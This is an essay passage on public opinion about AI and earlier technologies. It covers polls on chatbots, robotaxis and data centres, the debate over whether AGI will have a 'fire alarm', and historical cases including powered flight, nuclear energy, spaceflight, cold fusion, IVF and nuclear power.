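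Many people hold both feelings at once, though. *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026*, from the Social Science Research Council, reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common across 32 countries, and increasingly found in the same people. The YouGov survey found that 89% of Americans had at least one concern about using AI, most often privacy. Among those with concerns, 55% used it weekly, compared with 61% of those with none. So worries about using AI barely predict who uses it, whereas opinions of its effect on society predict it very well.

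The popular summary that people find AI good for themselves and bad for society fits opinion on jobs better than opinion on AI as a whole. Far more people expect job losses in general than fear for their own jobs. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, only 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their own daily lives, according to Qazinform's *15% of Americans would work for an AI boss, new study*. In YouGov's figures, weekly users were more than twice as likely to call AI's effect on society positive as negative.

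People don't always choose to use AI, because companies have added it to search engines and office software that people already relied on. Will Douglas Heaven argued in MIT Technology Review that people resent this push more than the technology itself. Search Engine Journal quotes his comparison with Facebook and Twitter, which billions of people joined despite growing hostility to the companies. On this view, rising use is poor evidence of approval.

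Some heavy users may become more demanding. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* reports research by the consultancy EY in which the most frequent British users, particularly educated office workers, were the most concerned. Because EY's research was about control, accountability and governance, its result only appears to contradict YouGov's finding. Someone who gives an AI system their work documents every day has more reason than a non-user to care who else can read them.

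### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are probably the closest test of how people respond when a once-implausible AI application arrives on public streets. They do a skilled job alone, their mistakes can kill, and passers-by encounter them whether or not they want to. Companies now run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, in several American cities. Yet Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found in February that more than nine in ten adults had never ridden in one.

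AAA, the American motoring association, has run the longest useful survey series, asking drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride (%) |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 |
| December 2017 | 63 |
| April 2018 | 73 |
| 2022 | 55 |
| 2023 | 68 |
| January 2025 | about 60 |

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In AAA's next survey, a few weeks later, the share of people afraid of self-driving cars was ten points higher. Korosec (2018) reports in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* that this reversed most of the previous year's improvement. The rise is well outside sampling error for polls of about 1,000 people. It was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64%, according to MIT Technology Review.

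The crash is a likely cause, but the surveys can't isolate its effect. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* notes that a driver also died that March in a Tesla using Autopilot. The December figure had fallen 15 points in less than a year, so it may have been unusually low, in which case some of the rise would have happened anyway. Automotive Fleet reports that fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than it rose after Herzberg's death, so changes of this size are evidently not rare in AAA's series.

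The crash did not raise fear permanently either, and by 2022 fewer drivers were afraid than before it happened. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* reports that six in ten were afraid in January 2025, close to the level of December 2017. Over those seven years, driverless cars went from experiments to a taxi service, and 74% of drivers had heard of robotaxis. Still, Kelley Blue Book reports that 53% said they would not choose to ride in one. Learning that the technology works seems to have done little to make people want it, although most of them knew of it only secondhand.

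Experience might change opinions more. Matthew Conde, a spokesman for AAA in Idaho who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, suggested that some fears "may quickly subside" once people have tried one. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites earlier studies in which people more directly familiar with autonomous vehicles were more likely to consider them safe. In AAA's 2019 survey, drivers who used features such as lane-keeping were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars, according to Insurance Journal (2019). This is a relative difference, so if 25% of other drivers trusted such cars, for example, 42% of those who used the features would.

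Self-selection weakens all this evidence, as it does comparisons of chatbot users with non-users, because nervous drivers may avoid cars with these features. It also affects before-and-after studies of test rides, since the most frightened people don't volunteer. In addition, guests of a car company may feel obliged to give polite answers. A better design would offer rides by lottery to people who had asked for one, then survey winners and losers some months later.

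Comparing a city that has robotaxis with one that doesn't is no easier. Companies choose where to launch, and have good reasons to choose places with friendly regulators and many technology workers. *Adopting AI* notes that people with careers in high technology were already more supportive of fully autonomous vehicles. San Francisco's residents might therefore have been more supportive than Cleveland's before the first robotaxi arrived. Because the services open in different cities at different times, researchers could survey residents before and after a launch and compare the change with that in cities where robotaxis haven't yet launched. The surveys would also cover the many residents who never ride in robotaxis but have to cross the road in front of them.

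National polls are nearly useless for measuring how riding in a driverless car affects fear of the technology. If 60% of the people who have ridden in one were afraid beforehand and none are now, the national figure would have fallen by only three points, because riders are just 5% of adults. AAA's survey of 888 adults, with its margin of error of 4.4 points, could not reliably detect a change that small. The flat trend in fear is therefore compatible with a large effect of riding. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a successful service in a few cities will by itself reassure the rest of the country.

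### Data centres

The data centres that train and run AI systems are buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity. For people who live nearby, a data centre may be the most visible effect of AI, and they didn't choose it. The benefits go mainly to users elsewhere. Neighbours may gain some tax revenue and construction work, but they could use the same chatbots if the data centre were built somewhere else.

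In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Their main reasons were electricity costs, water use and noise, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Opposition was probably still growing, since it rose about 12 points in the Annenberg panel between late winter and early summer. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October also found that most Americans opposed more data centres.

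Most of the opponents had used AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, only 27% of adults had never used it, so even if all of them were among the 65% who opposed a local data centre, the other 38 points came from people who had used AI.

People seem much more tolerant of data centres when the question is general. Ipsos (2026) found that in every country it surveyed, at least two in three people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the environmental harm from its data centres. That question leaves out noise, electricity bills and the prospect of a data centre in the respondent's own town. Many people would presumably also accept airports in general but object to one near their home.

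It is less clear whether opposition to data centres has anything to do with views on advanced AI. The reasons people give suggest that it doesn't, since they could make the same complaints about a large factory. The Annenberg panel also suggests that it doesn't. If growing fear of AI had caused the rise in opposition, pessimism about AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation should have risen too, but neither rose much.

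But stated reasons are not always the real ones. Someone who dislikes AI may talk about water at a planning meeting because the council can act on water but not on superintelligence. People who distrust AI companies may also be more likely to believe that a data centre will raise their bills. The panel's totals can't rule this out, because dislike of AI could make people receptive to a new complaint even if that dislike hasn't grown.

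A survey experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same demand for power and water, to everyone, but tell a random half that it was for AI and the rest that it was for storing films and photographs. If opposition were equally high in both groups, it would be mostly about the building. If it were much higher for AI, local campaigns would partly reflect objections to AI itself.

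How politicians should interpret opposition to data centres depends on whether people object to higher bills or to AI itself. Companies could reduce the first objection by paying for their own power supply, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the AI systems should not exist. Data centres could also make AI a more important issue to voters without changing their views of its long-term dangers, since someone who had never ranked AI among the top issues might do so once it affected their electricity bill.

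## Technologies disbelieved until they worked

People who worry about AI often cite aeroplanes, nuclear energy and spaceflight as evidence that the public, and many experts, won't believe in a technology until it works. If that is right, forecasts and arguments will persuade few people that transformative AI is coming. Unlike with those earlier technologies, though, we don't yet know whether the public's doubts about transformative AI are mistaken.

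### The fire alarm argument

The best-known version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly the full range of a person's intellectual abilities. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was answering people who thought that work on the dangers of AGI could wait for a clearer sign.

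Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When alone, 75% of students responded. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students seated with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% responded. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm to avoid seeming panicky, then take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

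Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI short of AGI would work like an alarm. Progress depends on the people who know the most, so how hard a problem seems to everyone else is a poor guide to when it will be solved. Tools also improve, so work that takes a laboratory months today may take a student a week in five years. Above all, a sceptic can always interpret an impressive result as evidence that the task was easier for a machine than people had supposed, rather than as progress in AI. The computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 showed some progress in AI, but it also supported the sceptic's interpretation.

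He also doubted that experts had a real model of the future. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, a small change in the questionnaire moved the forecast by decades. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of it happening within 44 years. Those asked when machines could take over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A commenter on the essay suggested that the second group may have wanted to be consistent with the dates they had just given for several individual occupations.

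Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people are not waiting for an alarm and don't need one. She accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious. But in a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stayed in the room even with a fire alarm ringing. She thinks that when alarms work, it's often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, or give nervous people something to point to besides their own fear. Most of these effects come in degrees. On her account, concern about a risk grows as evidence accumulates and a few people speak up early, which makes speaking up less embarrassing for others. Her examples were the ozone hole and genetic engineering, where she knew of no single event that settled the matter before people took precautions.

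Her evidence was fairly loose and included videos, tweets about people ignoring alarms, and what she called a tentative impression of history. Her reply also leaves open whether concern about AI will grow fast enough. Gradual concern was enough for the ozone layer because the damage took decades, and Yudkowsky fears that we won't have that long with AI.

Events have since tested part of the disagreement. Yudkowsky predicted that people would never, before the end, be able to call AGI imminent and act on it without fear of looking stupid. By September 2026, when industry leaders called for a slowdown, much of that embarrassment had faded, as Grace would have expected. But President Trump's response and the polls showed that people still did not generally agree it was time to act.

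### Powered flight, 1903 to 1908

Yudkowsky's first historical example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908, when he could tell it as a joke at his own expense. But there is plenty of evidence that other people doubted the brothers.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in October 1903 that even if a man did fly, he would fall as soon as he slowed down. On 8 December, a flying machine that Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had built with War Department money crashed into the Potomac River. Nine days later, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, the Wright brothers made four powered flights, the longest of which covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. According to Fred Kelly, in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, their neighbours in Dayton, Ohio, mostly ignored the news or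 put it down to unusual winds.

In the spring of 1904 the Wright brothers invited newspapers to watch them fly from a pasture near Dayton, and about a dozen reporters came. The engine ran badly, there was little wind, and the machine travelled about sixty feet. One or two reporters returned the next day, but the engine was still running badly, and none came again. By October 1905 the brothers could fly 24 miles in 38 minutes, beside a public road and a railway. Hundreds of people had seen them in the air, but the local papers printed almost nothing because, as a former city editor told the Wrights' biographer Fred Kelly, "We just didn't believe it."

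Many people who heard about the flights also didn't know enough to see why they mattered. The aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont had already flown round the Eiffel Tower in an airship held up by a bag of gas. When Wilbur told a reporter that he and Orville had steered their machine in a circle round the pasture, the reporter thought it a minor achievement. Orville told Luther Beard, who edited a Dayton paper, that they often stayed in the air for five minutes. Orville seemed to find this unremarkable, so Beard decided it wasn't news.

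Historians disagree about how far the Wrights themselves were to blame. Kelly, their authorised biographer, argued that reporters invented the brothers' secrecy to excuse having missed the story. According to East Carolina University, the brothers deliberately avoided the press in 1904 and 1905 for fear of revealing how they controlled the machine. Kelly's evidence of open invitations is fairly convincing for the start of 1904. It doesn't help much with the later period, because the Wrights stopped flying from October 1905 until 1908, so sceptics had no flights to watch for two and a half years. While the brothers were negotiating sales, they wouldn't let anyone see the aeroplane without a signed contract, according to Science 2.0.

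Some of the doubters had sensible reasons. In January 1906, Scientific American published an editorial doubting the Wright brothers' flights. It argued, as quoted in Historic Wings (2016), that the press would have uncovered such a story long before, and that the brothers would surely have offered their machine to their own government before the French. Both arguments rested on false premises. The press had ignored the story because it didn't believe it, and the Wrights had written to the War Department, which sent form letters back. By April the magazine was more respectful. In *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906), it printed the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights averaging a mile each.

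French experts had an even better reason to doubt the Wrights. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe To Fly* describes how they saw pictures of the Wrights' gliders in 1903, tried to copy them and failed. They concluded that the Wrights had achieved nothing much. Doubting a result that other specialists can't repeat is usually sensible, but in this case the French had missed the importance of controlling the machine in the air.

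A few people changed their minds without seeing a flight. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, went to Dayton on behalf of a relative in the French Aero Club and questioned witnesses, including a farmer who had watched the machine circle until he thought it would never stop. Weaver left convinced, but most of the club's members did not believe his report. The War Department's 1908 contract offered $25,000 for an aeroplane only if it passed set tests, so officials could sign it even if they expected the machine to fail.

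Public flights finally ended the argument. On 8 August 1908 Wilbur flew two circuits over a racecourse near Le Mans, before an audience that included many of his critics. One spectator said that "we are as children compared with the Wrights". In September Orville flew at Fort Myer, near Washington. Fewer than a thousand people came. Kelly thought this was because most people expected a fiasco, and he writes that widespread disbelief ceased after the flight.

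The public displays came four years and eight months after the first flight. Scientists, journalists, officials and the public had all doubted it, and most changed their minds because they or people they trusted could watch a demonstration. There were no opinion polls in 1908, so the public's views have to be guessed from newspapers and anecdotes. People may have repeated Kelly's anecdotes because they are unusually entertaining.

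### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1945

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The remark is the standard example of an expert dismissing a technology shortly before it arrived, though it is less damning in context.

Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process as a whole used more energy than it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog's account of the remark, compares the process to running a power station on antimatter made in a particle accelerator. Rutherford was right about the method he described. Nobody discovered fission until December 1938, although Yudkowsky writes that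 Rutherford was dismissing it.

The newspapers left out much of this detail. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported simply that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. When Rutherford's laboratory split the atom in 1932, a popular British paper had claimed on his authority that the world's electrical power might be multiplied 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. His 1933 remark may have been partly an attempt to correct such stories.

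Rutherford may also not have believed it. According to *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the possibility to delay a terrible weapon. That is hard to prove from what Rutherford didn't say, but Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that people would unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was misleading the public in what has become the best-known example of an expert's disbelief.

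The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in the same year. If each reaction releases neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the number of reactions grows exponentially. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that going from one nucleus to a useful amount of energy requires scaling up by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If each reaction sets off two more, that takes only about 67 doublings, since 2⁶⁷ is about 1.5 × 10²⁰.

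Szilard secretly patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Over the next few years, only one other physicist, Lev Landau, is known to have had it. Then the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium. The news became public in January 1939, and within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently seen that a chain reaction might be possible. This laboratory discovery almost immediately changed what the leading experts thought plausible, more than six years before anyone exploded a bomb.

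Yudkowsky's other main example is Fermi, who he writes was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later built a reactor in which it did. The figure comes from Szilard's later recollection that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said ten per cent. Fermi hadn't ruled the idea out, and he went on to do the experiments. The story shows that a leading expert was unsure, which is less surprising than if he had dismissed the possibility entirely.

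Persuading people that a bomb was possible did not by itself produce much action. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter, and he set up a committee. According to Ord, the committee's head filed away a crucial British report and did not show it to his scientists until a physicist flew over from Britain to ask about it. The American project spent more than a hundred times as much in its last three years as in its first three. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by Grace, concludes that Roosevelt's committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

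Nuclear energy is a much better example of secrecy than of public disbelief. Newspaper readers had some warning, since the New York Times discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions in April 1939, but governments hid the later evidence, so the public couldn't weigh it. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. This was decisive proof that the chain reaction worked, but few people knew about it. Everyone else found out about nuclear weapons from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

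Of these cases, the bombing of Hiroshima probably came closest to a worldwide alarm. But people can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about how to respond. As Grace points out, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima.

### Spaceflight, 1920 to 1969

In January 1920 newspapers reported on a paper by the American physicist Robert Goddard that suggested a rocket could reach the Moon. A New York Times editorial replied that a rocket couldn't work in space because it would have nothing to push against, and added that Goddard seemed to lack the knowledge "ladled out daily in high schools". A rocket moves forward because it throws gas backwards, with or without air, and Goddard had already tested small rockets in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 set off for the Moon.

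The editorial was written by a journalist, and any competent physicist could have corrected its mistake in 1920, so it is weak evidence of what experts thought. Later experts were more likely to doubt whether space travel was worth the money. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called it "utter bilge" in January 1956, less than two years before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. He wrongly predicted that nobody would pay for it and thought the money would be better spent on telescopes, but he didn't claim that it was physically impossible.

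Spaceflight is the first of these technologies with polling data. In 1949 Gallup asked Americans whether men in rockets would reach the Moon within fifty years, and 15% said yes while 70% said no. German V-2 rockets had begun falling on London five years earlier, but this frightening demonstration of rocketry had evidently not persuaded most Americans that people would reach the Moon by 1999.

By 1957, around the time the satellite Sputnik went up, 41% thought people would get there within 25 years, 25% thought it would take longer and the rest weren't sure. The earlier question had asked about 50 years. Anyone who expects something within 25 years also expects it within 50, so the share saying yes to the earlier question would have risen by at least 26 points.

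The historian Roger Launius attributes this change to advances in rocketry combined with a publicity campaign, rather than to Sputnik. From 1952 to 1954 the magazine Collier's ran illustrated articles on space travel by the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and others, and in 1955 Walt Disney put von Braun on television. If Launius is right, advocacy helped persuade people that space travel was plausible before anyone had launched a satellite. But progress in rocketry also made the advocates more believable, and two polls eight years apart can't show how much of the change was due to rocketry and how much to advocacy.

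Sputnik's effect on awareness is clearer. University of Michigan researchers surveyed Americans a few months before the launch and found that about half had heard nothing about satellites. When the researchers asked again in 1958, only about one in ten said they had heard nothing.

Of all these events, Sputnik best fits what Yudkowsky thought would never happen with AGI. Amateur radio operators around the world could pick up its signal, so people didn't have to rely on the Soviet government's claim. Sputnik was launched nearly twelve years before the Moon landing, and the United States set up NASA within a year of the launch. But much of the alarm was about Soviet missiles, and a sceptic could still have said that launching a satellite didn't prove people could be sent to the Moon.

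| Technology | First worked | Most people could check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | December 1903 | August–September 1908 | About 4 years 8 months |
| Nuclear chain reaction | December 1942 | August 1945 | 2 years 8 months |
| Satellite | October 1957 | October 1957 | Days |

These delays depended more on who could see the evidence than on how stubborn people were. They were longest when inventors or governments kept the technology out of sight, and almost disappeared when anyone with a radio could check. People also didn't need to find a technology useful to believe in it. Aeroplanes had hardly any practical uses in 1908, and few people had any use for a satellite in 1957.

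### Doubted technologies that did not arrive

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a small laboratory cell at room temperature. They said a palladium electrode in heavy water had given off more heat than chemical reactions could produce. Many journalists and some scientists were excited, and Utah's legislature voted $5 million for research. By May, several leading laboratories had tried and failed to repeat the experiment. In November a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of fusion, and nobody has built a working device since.

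The critics of cold fusion reasoned much like the French experts who had doubted the Wrights. In both cases, competent people tried to reproduce a surprising result, failed, and decided that there was probably nothing in it. The French were wrong, but the critics of cold fusion seem to have been right, so a scientist who had learned from the Wrights' story to ignore failed replications would have wasted years on cold fusion.

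Molecular nanotechnology has never been publicly demonstrated. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines called assemblers that would build objects atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that such machines couldn't control individual atoms as the idea required. Drexler replied that Smalley was attacking a design he had never proposed. The word "nanotechnology" came to refer mostly to new materials and smaller electronics, and forty years after the book nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Assemblers may still be possible, but a reader in 1986 who had learned only from the Wright brothers' success would have expected them much too soon.

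AI also belongs on this list. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Members of the public who doubted him were right that this wouldn't happen by 1985, even if most couldn't have explained why.

### How counting only successes inflates the lesson

People who argue from history usually start with technologies that worked and look for earlier dismissals of them. This method can show that experts sometimes dismiss technologies that turn out to work, but not how often the technologies they dismiss do, because it leaves out most of the failures.

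Suppose inventors propose 1,000 ambitious technologies, of which 100 work within twenty years. Experts dismiss 80 of the 100 that work and 855 of the 900 that don't. Writers later remember 90% of the dismissed technologies that worked, because they make good stories, but only 5% of those that failed. In this invented example, about 9% of the dismissed technologies worked, but about 63% of the dismissed technologies that writers remember did.

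| | Worked | Did not work | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Experts took seriously | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| Experts dismissed | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Experts dismissed and writers remembered | 72 | 43 | 63% |

In this example, someone who learns about technology from famous stories will conclude that about 63% of the things experts dismiss turn out to work. If the stories included only successes, that estimate would be 100%. The true figure is 8.6%, so the experts were right about 91% of the time when they dismissed something. They still look bad in hindsight because they dismissed four-fifths of everything that worked.

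The same example supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Someone who gives a proposal a 10% chance before hearing from the experts should lower it only to 8.6% after they dismiss it, because these experts dismiss almost everything. Yudkowsky claimed that experts who can't see how to build something sound equally confident whether it is two years away or fifty, not that a technology is about to arrive whenever an expert says it is fifty years away. The failures don't refute his claim, but they rule out treating disbelief as a sign that a technology is close.

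His claim that key technologies "very often" seem decades away five years before they arrive is harder to assess. It concerns only technologies that did arrive, so cold fusion doesn't count against it. But people retell some success stories because they are surprising, and a handful of these can't establish how often experts are surprised. Other successes were planned in public. In 1955, more than two years before Sputnik, the United States announced that it would launch a satellite. In the 1960s NASA worked towards the Moon to a deadline that President Kennedy had set in 1961.

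A fairer test would start from a list of predictions made before anyone knew the results. Gallup's 1949 poll provides a very small one. Besides the Moon, Gallup asked about other things that might happen within fifty years, and most Americans expected a cure for cancer and atomic-powered trains and aeroplanes. They were too sceptical about the Moon and too optimistic about the other two, so the Moon question alone gives the false impression that the public always expected too little.

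## Technologies whose acceptance changed after people saw them in use

The Wright brothers' critics gave in once they had seen an aeroplane fly, because their objection was that the machine didn't work. People also oppose some technologies that they know work. Millions have wanted nuclear reactors closed, though nobody doubts that reactors produce electricity. In the terms used for AI opinion, a demonstration can settle a plausibility belief without changing evaluation or policy preferences.

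Pollsters have followed in vitro fertilisation, nuclear power and genetically modified food for decades. All three work, and the public received them very differently.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) involves fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. In the popular account, the idea horrified the public until they saw a healthy baby. A column in the magazine Reason says "revulsion" quickly turned into approval, and cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". The Center for Genetics and Society's *happy birthday louise* argues that the first reaction was joy and hope, and that people who want the public to accept cloning are rewriting the history. Both sources have a stake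 in the answer, since people often use the story of IVF to argue about whether to trust first reactions to a new technology.

The polls don't establish whether the first IVF birth, in July 1978, changed American opinion. Gallup and Harris both surveyed Americans in early August, within two weeks of the birth, and the US Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) reprints the results. Gallup found that 60% favoured the operation and 27% opposed it. But Gallup had described the procedure and asked people to choose between two views, that it was "not natural" and that it let a husband and wife have a child they couldn't otherwise have. That differs from the question asked in 1969, whether the procedure was against God's will, and American attitudes to sex and family changed a lot between the two polls. A poll from June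 1978 might have shown that most people already approved.

The August polls show how quickly a majority can accept a technology that almost nobody has used. The world's only IVF baby was ten days old at the time. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003) reports that 93% of Gallup's 2,684 respondents had heard of the birth, and 53% said they would use IVF themselves if they wanted a child and couldn't have one.

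The approval was conditional, though. Of the 1,501 American women Harris interviewed, 52% approved of IVF, 24% disapproved and 24% weren't sure. 85% said it should be available to married couples who couldn't otherwise have children, but only 22% would have allowed it for single women who couldn't have children, and 11% for gay people. The birth of one healthy baby had shown that IVF could work, but 63% of the women wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects.

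Three-quarters of the people who could explain IVF to Gallup favoured it, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. The board's main report to HEW, then the US health department, concluded that more knowledge had "led to greater acceptance". But education may have produced both the knowledge and the approval. In the same tables, college-educated respondents were three times as likely as those with only a grade-school education to explain IVF fully (55% against 18%), and they also favoured it far more often (74% against 30%). The same problem affects comparisons between people who use chatbots and people who don't.

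The best evidence on what happened to public opinion as treatment spread comes from Australia. In *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003) analysed 14 polls from 1981 to 2001 that each asked about 1,000 people the same question. They knew of no other series like it, for Britain or anywhere else. The table shows the main question alongside others that the pollsters asked less often.

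| Approve (%) | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for married couples who can't have children | 77 (1981) | 86 (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45 (1982) | 65 (1993) |
| Surrogacy | 32 (1982, payment not mentioned) | 30 if paid, 53 if unpaid (1993) |
| Donor sperm for single women | 18 (1993) | 38 (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7 (1993) | 31 (2000) |

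Approval of IVF for married couples fell eight points in the year after the first poll, more than chance would explain in samples of that size. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that bad publicity about matters such as discarding embryos caused the drop. Support then recovered, averaging 74.8% across the polls from July 1982 to January 1997 and 85.6% in those of 2000 and 2001. Most of the acceptance came before most of the use. Approval was already 77% when the first Australian births were news, and it rose about nine points over the next twenty years, by the end of which nearly two in every hundred Australian babies were IVF babies.

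Embryo donation is the clearest case of undecided people forming a view. Disapproval was 30% in both years, while the undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, so the net gain in approval came entirely from people who had been undecided. The large, fast increases in approval for single and lesbian women are harder to attribute to IVF, because Australians were also becoming more tolerant of unconventional families in general. Someone who had come to think that lesbians should be able to have children would approve of donor sperm without learning anything new about it.

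Americans now approve of IVF about as widely as Australians do. Catholic Review reports that 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable in Gallup's May 2024 poll, and only birth control scored higher on Gallup's list of 19 issues. Acceptance of discarding unused embryos has grown much less. Opinion was divided on destroying frozen embryos in 2024, as it had been in 1978, when 45% of the women in the Harris poll would have let doctors discard spare embryos and 40% would not.

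### The Browns and the press

British evidence about the first IVF birth comes mainly from media coverage. Dow (2018), in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, collected over 140 articles from the national daily newspapers of 1978. The Daily Mail, which had bought exclusive rights to the story, presented Lesley Brown as shy, home-loving and extraordinarily determined, and her husband John, a railway lorry driver, as devoted to her. Reporters wrote about the marriage, the couple's fourteen years of trying for a child and their ordinariness, but little about the status of embryos. Dow argues that this coverage made IVF look like simply a way to help married couples have babies, and that it helped people come to see IVF as normal so quickly.

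This is plausible and consistent with the American figures, in which 61% of the women who approved of IVF said they did so because it helps people who want children. But Dow studied articles rather than readers, and public opinion may have influenced the coverage instead, if editors printed a sympathetic story because they expected readers to sympathise.

The public's reception of IVF also depended heavily on the health of the first baby, Louise Brown. *A Baby Named Louise* recounts that doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days, and that the newspaper group would pay the full sum only if she was not "significantly malformed". She later appeared naked in the television documentary *To Mrs Brown… A Daughter*, so that viewers could see that nobody was hiding anything. The film was in effect a demonstration, and *Looking into the Test Tube* argues that its pictures of a healthy-looking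 six-week-old linked the technology to happiness and the future. Brown has written that it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. Prenatal testing, and an agreement to abort if the foetus was abnormal, had made a visible abnormality less likely, but Steptoe and Edwards, the doctor and the scientist behind the birth, couldn't rule it out.

The first IVF birth, in 1978, may have mattered more to the establishment than to the public. A biographical article, *Robert Edwards*, describes British medical bodies and the government as almost viscerally opposed to IVF beforehand and willing to engage seriously only afterwards. Parliament took more than a decade longer to legislate.

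### Nuclear power

Nuclear power went the other way. Americans supported it when it was fairly new, and then turned against it after a serious accident.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and nobody is known to have died. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Two series of American polls cover these accidents. CBS News, at first with the New York Times, asked about building more nuclear plants, and Gallup asked about using nuclear energy as one source of electricity.

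| Date | Build more plants: approve (%, CBS News) | Use nuclear energy: favour (%, Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69 | – |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46 | – |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34 | – |
| July 2008 | 57 | – |
| March 2010 | – | 62 |
| Early March 2011, days before Fukushima | – | 57 |
| Late March 2011, after Fukushima | 43 | – |
| March 2012 | – | 57 |
| March 2016 | – | 44 |
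| March 2025 | – | 61 |

Support for nuclear power in CBS polls fell 23 points between the surveys before and after Three Mile Island, 12 points for Chernobyl and 14 for Fukushima. All three drops probably overstate the effect of the accidents, because the surveys were nearly two years apart for Three Mile Island, seven for Chernobyl and almost three for Fukushima, so the drops also reflect whatever else happened in between. In other American polls, opponents outnumbered supporters by the early 1980s, which means that much of the fall recorded in 1986 had come before Chernobyl. The anti-nuclear movement was also growing in the 1970s, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident.

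In a Gallup poll taken the week before Fukushima, 57% of Americans favoured nuclear power, and the figure was the same a year later. Taken together, the two series most likely mean that Fukushima frightened Americans only for months. Support didn't reach its low point until 2016, when fuel was cheap and people had less reason to want another source of energy. By 2025 it was back within a percentage point of its 2010 peak.

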